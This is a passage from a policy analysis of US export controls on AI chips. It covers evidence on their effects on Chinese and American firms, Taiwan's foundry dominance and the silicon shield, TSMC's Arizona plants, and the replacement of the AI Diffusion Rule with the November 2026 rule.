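Most studies of firms use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the restricted companies filed 100 patents a year before the restriction and 110 afterwards, while the unrestricted ones went from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is minus 20 patents a year, even though the restricted companies now file more than before. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown alike. It also misses anything that helps both groups equally, such as a national subsidy that Beijing introduces in response.

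The studies mainly cover the Entity List and similar lists, because these name specific companies, which can be compared with unlisted ones. The October 2022 rules on AI chips apply to all of China, so they leave no unrestricted Chinese companies for comparison.

### Patents at targeted Chinese companies

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) followed about 28,000 Chinese companies that had filed patents in at least three years between 2006 and 2021. The US government had put 182 of them on the Entity List. Cao and colleagues compared these with untargeted companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the targeted companies and had similar patents. They measured patent quality partly by how often later patents cited a patent within three years, relative to others of the same year, field and patent office.

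Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, summarise their 2024 study, which combines patents from 2000 to 2021 with the accounts of listed companies. Zhang et al. (2025) also studied listed Chinese companies, using data from 2017 to 2022. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* covers targeted companies, their competitors and their suppliers.

The results conflict for the targeted companies but agree for the companies that supply them with goods or technology.

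| Study | Targeted companies | Companies that supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Fewer patents, of lower quality | Modestly more patents |
| Han and colleagues | Less innovation and lower profits | Higher productivity and more original inventions |
| Zhang et al. | More patents and research spending | Not studied |
| *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* | More innovation | More innovation, mainly at state-owned companies |

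Jin and colleagues, whose own work is on open software, cite Han's study as evidence that American restrictions spurred domestic substitution. That is true of the suppliers, but the targeted companies and their customers did worse. In Han's study, China's dependence on American technology also peaked in about 2009, long before the chip controls.

Cao and colleagues traced the fall in patents entirely to companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Between 2002 and 2012, American inventors contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted under the main foreign and international systems. The fall was smaller for companies that already had many patents and for companies in fields where China was close to the American level.

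Patent counts are a poor measure of capability. A company that invents a substitute for an American part may earn a patent without being able to do anything it couldn't do before. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel". They find that Chinese companies in sectors with weaker links to American technology file more patents but have lower profits and productivity. Counts can also fall when ability hasn't, because a company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to file patents abroad. Citations help identify important inventions, but they don't measure how many dies work on a wafer or how many wafers a factory can process. Manufacturers often keep their knowledge of how to improve either secret instead of patenting it.

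### Losses at American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what the restrictions cost American companies. They identified 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when Washington restricted a Chinese customer of an American supplier, affecting 156 suppliers. Over the following 20 days, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse on average than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

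They then compared the accounts of 126 affected suppliers with those of other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The data ran from three years before the restriction to three years after.

| Measure | Effect on affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Fell by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | Fell by 20% of its average |
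| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |

The suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that Washington had not targeted. They ended 50–75% more of these relationships than similar exporters and formed 60–68% fewer new ones in China, probably because they feared breaking the rules or expected more restrictions. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. If untargeted Chinese companies also lost American suppliers, the patent studies, which compare them with targeted companies, understate the harm to both groups.

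The figures from the accounts may be somewhat too high. Washington restricted some customers several times, and Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose shares fell most after a later restriction rather than the first. Leaving them out favours suppliers whose investors expected the first restriction to hurt. They report similar but less precise results when they include all suppliers. The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not money they had already lost.

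CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is more reassuring about American technology. It covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading American and allied chip companies, and uses their statements to investors to classify them as affected or unaffected by the controls.

| Change from the two years before to the two years after | Affected companies | Other companies |
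|---|---|---|
| Research spending, Huawei's 2019 listing | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings, Huawei's 2019 listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending, October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

One likely explanation for the difference after 2022, according to CSIS, is that the companies affected by the October 2022 rules were those selling to AI data centres, and demand from those data centres soared soon afterwards. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out. The difference therefore does not mean that controls encourage research, but the study does show that the controls did not stop these companies from spending much more on it. With less AI demand, the loss of Chinese customers might have hurt them more.

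*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models a much harsher policy, a complete break with China. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of chip-industry sales in the first year. Companies in mainland China would gain only about $9 billion in sales, compared with $21 billion for South Korean companies and $15 billion for companies in the European Union. If allied governments did not join such a ban, their companies would gain more than China's in the first year.

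### How the targeted companies replaced suppliers

The Chinese customers adjusted faster than their American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that targeted Chinese companies ended more relationships with American suppliers than other Chinese companies did, but formed enough new ones with Chinese suppliers to keep their total number of supplier relationships roughly unchanged. Non-American companies that already sold to the targeted companies also saw their own revenue rise, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

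*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that after Washington restricted a customer, the shares of its American suppliers did 2.93% worse than predicted, while those of its Chinese suppliers did 3.48% better. Investors seem to have expected restricted companies to replace American suppliers with Chinese ones. But a company can replace every supplier it loses and still end up with worse parts, which a count of suppliers would not show.

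Most of this evidence comes from an earlier period, when controls were milder. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List in 2014–18 and 50 a year in 2019–22. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, more in those two years than in the previous nine combined, although many of these additions concerned exports to Russia.

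### Why a ban can encourage or prevent innovation

The theory of induced innovation helps explain why suppliers gained while many targeted companies did not. A ban works like an extreme price rise, and the British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something a business needs becomes more expensive, people try harder to invent ways of using less of it.

A company should invest in a new product if the chance of success multiplied by the profit from success exceeds the cost. Suppose a Chinese toolmaker would need $1 billion to develop a machine. With foreign competition, it has a 40% chance of success and would earn $2 billion if it succeeded. The expected return is $0.8 billion, less than the cost, so it does not invest. A ban on foreign machines raises the profit from success to $5 billion, but it also lowers the chance of success by taking away foreign parts, software and expert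 help.

If the chance falls to 30%, the expected return is $1.5 billion and the toolmaker goes ahead. At 5%, the expected return is $0.25 billion, which is too little even with a guaranteed market. Etching tools resemble the 30% case and EUV machines the 5% case, although the Chinese government is paying for EUV anyway.

Export controls also give customers a reason to pay more for a secure supply. If a manufacturer expects a 10% chance each year of losing a foreign supplier, and the loss would cost it $500 million, it should be willing to pay up to $50 million a year extra for a domestic one. Because the threat of a ban is enough to create this demand, the demand can outlast the ban. This may be one reason Beijing didn't return to buying Nvidia's chips freely when Washington allowed it.

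The controls directly cut off the targeted companies from American technology, but their suppliers can often still buy it. These suppliers also get the larger market, so the theory predicts that they will benefit most. Sastry and colleagues expected the controls to strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American technology, but thought this would be "incredibly challenging". They also warned that if China succeeded, governments would find it harder to regulate AI through chips.

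### Controls that are too strict or too loose

Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a game-theoretic model of export controls, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), controls that are too strict can speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too loose allow persistent evasion. The most effective controls lie in between and keep compliance costs manageable for exporters.

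A simple formula, not taken from Yoon and colleagues, illustrates how such a middle point can arise. Let s be the strictness of the controls, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete ban with no evasion). The rival imports 100(1 − s) units of computing power and makes an extra ks² units because of the controls, where k measures how strongly its industry responds. The rival's total computing power is lowest at s = 50/k, or at a complete ban if k is 50 or less.

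| Response of the rival's industry (k) | Best strictness (s) | Rival's total at that strictness | Rival's total under a complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 58 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 75 | 100 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 83 | 150 |

Controls can therefore be too strict only if the response is large relative to the imports they prevent. In 2026 it probably isn't, because Huawei's entire output is only 29 units for every 100 in McGuire's scenario of open H200 sales. That figure would exceed 50 only if China would otherwise have imported fewer than about 1.8 million H200s.

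*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* presents a different model, in which the United States moves first, using its lead in chips to force costly trade-offs on China, and China responds. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' result, since a country can spend heavily on substitution and still innovate faster because of it. Such models clarify what the dispute depends on, but only evidence can settle how strongly China's industry responds.

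### An invented example with a crossover

The response also grows over time. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes an emerging consensus that the controls have held China back in the short term, but its author suspects that within a few years the cost to American industry may harm US security more than the controls protect it.

Suppose that without export controls, a country imports 100 units of computing power a year, and its own industry makes 5 units in year 0 and grows by 50% a year. With controls, it imports 20 units a year, but its own output doubles every year.

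| Year | Supply without controls | Supply with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 25 |
| 1 | 108 | 30 |
| 2 | 111 | 40 |
| 3 | 117 | 60 |
| 4 | 125 | 100 |
| 5 | 138 | 180 |
| 6 | 157 | 340 |

The controlled country gets less new computing power each year through year 4 and more from year 5. Chips last several years, so its accumulated total matters too. If no chips wear out, that total stays lower until year 7.

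The date of the crossover depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Changed assumption | First year in which the controlled country gets more |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The country would have imported only 50 units a year anyway | 4 |
| Its output would have grown by 80% a year without controls | 6 |
| Its output doubles for three years, then grows by 50% | 7 |
| Its output grows by only 60% a year with controls | 8 |
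| Imports would have grown by 30% a year without controls | 8 |
| Imports would have grown by 50% a year without controls | 11 |
| Its output grows by 50% a year with or without controls | Never |

Huawei's estimated growth from 2025 to 2026 is slower than the doubling in the example. If an Ascend 910B counts as half a 910C, Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates come to about 580,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is about 50% higher. Shipments nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025, but dies from TSMC and stockpiled Korean memory made much of that growth possible. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 would require Huawei's output to roughly double every year from 2026.

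These figures cover only China under export controls, so a 50% rise in one year could have happened whether the controls sped Huawei up, slowed it down or made no difference.

The least realistic assumption is probably that imports would have stayed at 100 without controls. Nvidia's sales to China grew by about 70% a year between the financial years ending in January 2023 and January 2025, even with controls in force for most of that time. If imports had kept growing at that rate without controls, the crossover in the example would take nearly 20 years. Such growth could not last that long, and Beijing might have limited imports anyway. But Nvidia's chips improve every year, so a China free to buy them would probably have imported much more computing power in 2026 than in 2022. Chinese industry therefore has to catch up with a rising level of imports, so any crossover would come later than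 in the basic example.

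## Dependence on Taiwan's foundries

Nvidia's lead over Huawei depends on factories in Taiwan. Nvidia owns no foundry, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, also counts chipmakers with their own factories, such as Intel, and expects TSMC's share to be 44% this year.

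Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips depends on what counts as advanced. The US International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* puts it at more than 90%. Oxford Analytica's *Taiwan's semiconductor industry faces uncertainty abroad and structural constraints at home* gives 69% for 2022, but it counts everything at 10 nm and below, including older processes. The higher figure is more relevant to AI chips because Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3 nm process, and in 2026 TSMC runs its 3 nm and 2 nm lines only in Taiwan. 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on TSMC's October earnings call, attributes 41% of the company's third-quarter wafer revenue to those two generations.

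### Why production is hard to move

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production. A customer that changes foundries also has to adapt its design to the new foundry's process and test it, which Wei estimates takes about five years, including the time to prepare the capacity. If supplies from Taiwan stopped, Nvidia would have to adapt and test its designs before Samsung could manufacture them.

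A foundry can have an advanced process and still struggle to win customers for it. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung's share of the foundry market has slipped since then, and Counterpoint Research thinks the company still needs a better 2 nm yield to win orders.

Raising yield means finding and fixing many small faults, which is easier with experienced engineers and suppliers nearby. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips because of its cluster of chip companies and large pool of skilled engineers. Keeping up is also expensive. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, more than the roughly $47.5 billion that China's national chip fund raised in 2024.

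Packaging is a second reason for depending on Taiwan. In its main method, CoWoS, TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, attaches logic dies and memory stacks to each one with thousands of tiny solder bumps, then cuts the wafer up. The wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die, but each failed package wastes working dies and scarce memory. A package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks has ten parts to attach, so if each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, about 10% of packages fail.

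Large packages also use up wafers quickly. The largest die a foundry can print is about 850 mm², and TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times that area. By area alone, at most 16 of these packages fit on a standard wafer. The same wafer has room for 83 of the largest dies, enough for 41 two-die chips. One wafer of logic dies can therefore need more than two wafers of packaging.

TSMC is targeting 125,000 packaging wafers a month, according to Zeng, compared with 165,000 for its 3 nm process. Part of the new capacity is in Chiayi county, where *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes sugarcane fields giving way to one of the world's largest packaging bases. Even so, Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, as a way to relieve the shortage.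 Packaging may therefore spread beyond Taiwan sooner than the newest logic processes do.

### The Arizona factories

TSMC's Arizona project began in 2020 as a $12 billion investment. It has grown to $265 billion, for ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Donald Trump said at a ceremony on 4 December 2026 that the investment was $365 billion, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC has not raised the total. Wei said in July that the latest $100 billion had no firm schedule and would depend on the market.

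The table combines accounts from GeekRadar, 张, Chen (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026) and Electronics360 (*TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs*, 2026).

| Plant | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
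| Fifth factory | Not announced | Construction began in December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

Yields at TSMC's first Arizona factory are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple says the factory is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If the chips average 100 mm², about 640 fit on a wafer, so 100 million of them would need roughly 156,000 wafers, slightly fewer than TSMC aims to produce each month on its 3 nm process.

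TSMC's chips cost more to make abroad than in Taiwan. The company expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points over the next several years. Two points of its expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion come to about $3.5 billion, which TSMC can afford with a gross margin of 66%.

A more serious limitation is that TSMC has no packaging plant running in Arizona, so AI chips made there generally go to Taiwan to be joined with their memory. If a blockade cut Taiwan off next year, Nvidia would get few finished chips from Arizona.

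US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wants the United States to have 40% of leading-edge chipmaking by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40 percent of the island's semiconductor capacity*. By then TSMC is likely to have only two or three Arizona factories in volume production. Over the next several years it plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about seven in ten of its new plants will be in Taiwan. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, doubts that American capacity will ever match the island's, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55% of advanced production in 2030, according to SemiMedia.

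### Taiwan's export rules and its deal with Washington

Taiwan's government also limits which processes TSMC can take abroad, and has changed how strict those limits are. In January 2025 the economy minister at the time said companies should decide for themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. Later that year parliament amended the Industrial Innovation Act. TechSpot describes the result as an "N-1" rule, under which overseas factories must stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. In December 2025 a deputy science minister, Lin Faa-jeng, told parliament that the government now followed N-2, a gap of two generations, according to TVBS News.

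How much the N-2 rule would restrict TSMC's Arizona plants depends on how officials count generations. TSMC plans to start its 1.4 nm process in Taiwan in 2028 and wants to make both 2 nm and 1.6 nm chips in Arizona by the end of the decade. If officials count 1.6 nm as a separate generation, it would be only one generation behind once the 1.4 nm process starts, and N-2 would allow Arizona to make only the 2 nm chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reports a more lenient example from Lin, in which TSMC could take 1.6 nm abroad once it had developed a 1.4 nm or 1.2 nm process in Taiwan.

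So far, construction has delayed TSMC's production in Arizona more than the law has. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022 and will begin making them in Arizona nearly five years later.

The trade deal that Taiwan and the United States reached in January 2026, however, gives TSMC a financial reason to expand in Arizona. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the deal provides for $250 billion of direct investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies, and another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain. In return, Washington agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and to give Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States duty-free import allowances in proportion to the capacity they add. In July, after TSMC announced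 the extra $100 billion in U.S. investment, Taiwan's government said it would still work to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

Taiwan also tightened its rules on sales to China in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need a licence to send them controlled goods. American rules already barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips, although Huawei had got round them through a proxy. Taiwan's listing also affects local firms that supply materials, equipment and construction services to chip factories.

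Enforcement was weaker than the listing suggests. In June 2026 Taiwan still did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). By November the economy ministry was planning to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule as part of the trade agreement (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026). This would let Taiwanese prosecutors act against smugglers under their own law.

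### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see the chip industry as protection as well as a business. Taipei Times (2025) describes the "silicon shield", the idea that the factories discourage China from invading or blockading the island and give the United States a reason to defend it. Both countries need the chips, so both would lose if a war stopped production.

Export controls could weaken the deterrent effect of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. A Chinese government considering an attack on Taiwan would weigh the loss of those chips, and it has less to lose if TSMC may no longer supply China with AI chips. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has made this argument. He would rather let China buy chips made in Taiwan but restrict its access to chipmaking tools.

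One reply to Thompson is that China still buys many Taiwanese chips. Customers in China provided about 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or roughly $10 billion. That figure excludes the processors in Chinese phones that TSMC makes for companies such as Qualcomm and MediaTek, and the chips that Chinese factories build into products for Apple. The controls don't restrict most of this trade. The reply is a good one for now, but it will become less convincing if Chinese foundries replace more of these imports.

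Another reply is that Beijing's aims in Taiwan have little to do with chips. The People's Republic has claimed the island since 1949, and TSMC was founded only in 1987. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows Beijing to use force if Taiwan separates from China or if peaceful unification fails. Leaders who thought unification was worth a war would probably not change their minds over access to processors. If that is right, the shield was never very strong, and the controls cannot have weakened it much.

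China could not run Taiwan's chip factories if it captured them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories "not operable", because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. If China went to war over Taiwan, it would presumably get no servicing or spare parts for the factories' ASML machines.

But China might gain from destroying factories that only its rival can use. If a halt in Taiwanese chip production cut Nvidia's output by 95% and left Huawei's intact, the 26-fold lead in computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia in 2026 would shrink to 1.3-fold. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. That threat would be a poor deterrent if Beijing saw the loss of the factories as an advantage.

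That comparison exaggerates what China would gain, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year from 2026, it would take until 2030 to make as much computing power as Nvidia made in 2026 alone. Doubling would also be much harder in a war, because China would probably lose the foreign tools and parts its foundries still need.

### What a blockade or war would cost

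Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan involving the United States would cost the world about $10 trillion. Its model combines the loss of Taiwan's chips with disrupted shipping, trade barriers between China and the American side, and a financial shock. Bloomberg also estimated the cost of a blockade without a war. The figures below are changes in economic output in the first year.

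| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −12.2% | −40% |
| China | −8.9% | −16.7% |
| United States | −3.3% | −6.7% |
| World | −5% | −10.2% |

The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in December 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting any sanctions or military escalation. Most of that was revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips, up to $1.6 trillion a year. Revenue includes the cost of parts and materials, so this figure is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's.

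Both estimates predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's revenue was $69 billion in 2023 and is about two and a half times that in 2026, so a halt would now cost more. Much of the growth comes from AI chips for American companies, so the American share of the loss has probably risen.

China would still lose a larger share of its economy than the United States in either scenario, and much of that loss would come from lost trade with its main customers. Export controls on AI chips barely affect that part of the loss. If economic costs deter Beijing at all, its trade with the rest of the world probably does more to protect Taiwan than TSMC does. That protection has limits too, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite clear warnings of severe sanctions.

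### How production in Arizona changes the argument

Moving production to the United States weakens the American side of the silicon shield. If Nvidia could get all its chips from Arizona, Washington would have one less reason to defend Taiwan, though it would still have others, such as its alliance with Japan. This helps explain why Taiwan wants to keep its newest processes at home.

The same move reduces what China could gain by destroying the factories. If plants in the United States could make and package a third of Nvidia's 2026 output, Nvidia would still produce almost nine times as much computing power as Huawei after a halt in Taiwan, instead of 1.3 times. China would then have less reason to attack, so the factories in Arizona could make Taiwan safer in this respect, even though they also make Taiwan less necessary to Washington.

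Foundries in Arizona make little difference to China's dependence on Taiwan. American rules would keep Chinese companies from ordering advanced AI chips in Arizona, just as they do in Taiwan, and most of the ordinary chips China buys would still come from the island. The Arizona foundries also wouldn't make Taiwanese factories any easier for China to run if it captured them.

The timetable limits all of these effects. The first Arizona packaging plant may open in 2028, and TrendForce forecasts that Taiwan will still have more than half of the world's advanced production in 2030. For the rest of the decade, a war that stopped Taiwan's factories would also stop most of the production that America's lead in AI chips depends on.

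## The AI Diffusion Rule, its 2026 successor, and countries that cannot build their own chips

Nearly every country that uses AI chips gets them from Taiwan's factories, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government decide who may buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration used that power to limit AI computing for most of the world. The next administration never enforced the limits, and in November 2026 it replaced them with a rule aimed at data centres that serve Chinese companies. China has responded to American controls by building up its own chip industry, which most other countries cannot do.

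### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send AI chips to any country, with exceptions for some countries.

| Group | Members | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland | No cap, if the buyer certifies that it follows the rules |
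| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Capped for 2025–27 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of refusal |

The middle group had about 150 members, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. It included Poland and the Baltic states, which belong to NATO and have strongly supported American security policy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that Washington favoured allies whose export controls it trusted to stop chips from reaching China.

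The cap for each middle country was a total processing performance of 790 million over the three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Once a country had used up its allocation, officials would refuse further licences.

Several kinds of purchase did not count towards the cap. A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence. A local company that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could also build in middle countries under a single authorisation, but BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) required them to keep at least half of their AI chips in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle country. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's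 H20 were also exempt, so countries could have imported unlimited numbers of them to run models.

Most countries would never have reached the cap. If 150 countries had each used all of it, they would have bought 7.5 million H100-equivalents in three years, about a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The cap mattered to the few countries with large data centre plans. Malaysia expected to have about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's AI chips. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 50,000 allowed under the cap would need 70 megawatts, or 2% of the 3.5 gigawatts.

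CSIS ranks India as the next hardest hit, with about three gigawatts planned, and Brazil as the most affected country in Latin America. But the rule would have helped buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who already needed a licence for any AI chip, by letting them buy limited numbers without one.

The cap alone would not have stopped middle countries from training powerful models. The rule also controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly the level CSIS treats as the frontier. At 35% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 67 days, though a country would have had to put its whole allocation in one cluster. The larger obstacle was that a fixed allocation would have fallen further behind each year as leading training runs grew.

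The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the result as a two-tiered world order and predicted the policy would backfire. CSIS's analysis objected less to the size of the cap than to its message. It argued that few middle countries were likely to lead in AI anyway, but that telling them "you are not allowed to try" would make them resent depending on Washington.

CSIS also thought the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and extend it. Instead, after protests from industry and foreign governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. An older requirement still obliged exporters to get a licence before supplying AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as BIS (2026) reminded them in guidance in May 2026. But a data centre that merely rented computing power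 to such companies could usually buy the chips freely. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect three days later. It places restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies and on selling chips to five countries, but has no national caps.

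The rental control applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that AI chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a total processing performance above 12 million. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 210 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which fill about three racks. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, spent enough on servers to be far above the threshold.

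Data centres that provided more than this before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide case by case. The rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance can therefore go on renting chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but its supplier may need a licence if ByteDance trains a large language model on them.

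The other control requires a licence to sell AI chips to buyers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

| Destination | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
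| France, Japan and other favoured allies | No cap | No licence |
| Poland, India, Switzerland | Cap | No licence |
| Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil | Cap | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Cap | Licence, as before 2025 |

The new rule is much more generous to most of the middle group. For the five named countries, it could be better or worse than the cap, depending on how many licences officials grant. The rule also favours American operators over local ones. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, can bring in chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company building there has to apply for one and wait.

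Malaysian data centres may lose customers as well. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18% of the country's planned capacity. If operators can't get licences for that work, they will have to find other tenants for data centres they have already borrowed money to build.

BIS says the commerce secretary may add countries to the list of five, and that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Washington announced the rule as Donald Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping, which added to the uncertainty for third countries. AsiaOne points out that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings. If the rule is partly a bargaining tool, a deal between Washington and Beijing could change what a company in Kuala Lumpur is allowed to buy.

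### Why few countries can respond as China did

China's response to the controls relied on two decades of earlier work and about $150 billion of public money, roughly Kenya's annual economic output.

TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona covers 13 plants, or about $20 billion each. A country that only wants to use AI would need to spend far less than that.

| | Leading-edge chip factory | Cluster of 1,000 H100s |
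|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $20 billion | $25 million for the chips, about $40 million with servers |
| Electricity | 100 megawatts or more | About 1.4 megawatts |
| Staff | Thousands | Dozens at most |
| Customers | Companies around the world | One university or ministry could be enough |

For the price of the factory, a government could buy about 500 such clusters. A government that built the factory would also have to find engineers who know how to raise yields, which they learn mainly on the job in other factories. TSMC expected its first three factories in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people, and it could send experienced staff from Taiwan. A newcomer has no such staff, and its best graduates can earn more abroad.

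Demand is an equally serious problem. A wafer has room for about 41 of the largest two-die AI chips. If a factory processed 20,000 wafers a month and 60% of the chips worked, it would make 5.9 million working chips a year, equal to Nvidia's entire output for 2026. The factory could also make phone chips, but no small country could use more than a tiny part of its output. Chinese foundries could sell second-best chips to Huawei and other companies at home, but a Kenyan or Chilean foundry would have to compete with TSMC for foreign customers from its first day.

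Denying countries advanced chips can therefore speed up domestic chipmaking in very few of them. The others can only change suppliers, use less computing power or try to get the ban lifted.

Many countries that cannot build their own chips have little AI computing to lose. An Oxford study described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* counted the places where public cloud companies offer AI computing.

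| | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries hosting AI computing in a public cloud | 33 |
| Countries with chips suitable for training | 24 |
| Countries with chips suitable only for running models | 9 |
| Cloud hubs worldwide | 132 |
| Hubs in the United States | 26 |
| Hubs in China | 22 |
| Hubs in the European Union | 27 |

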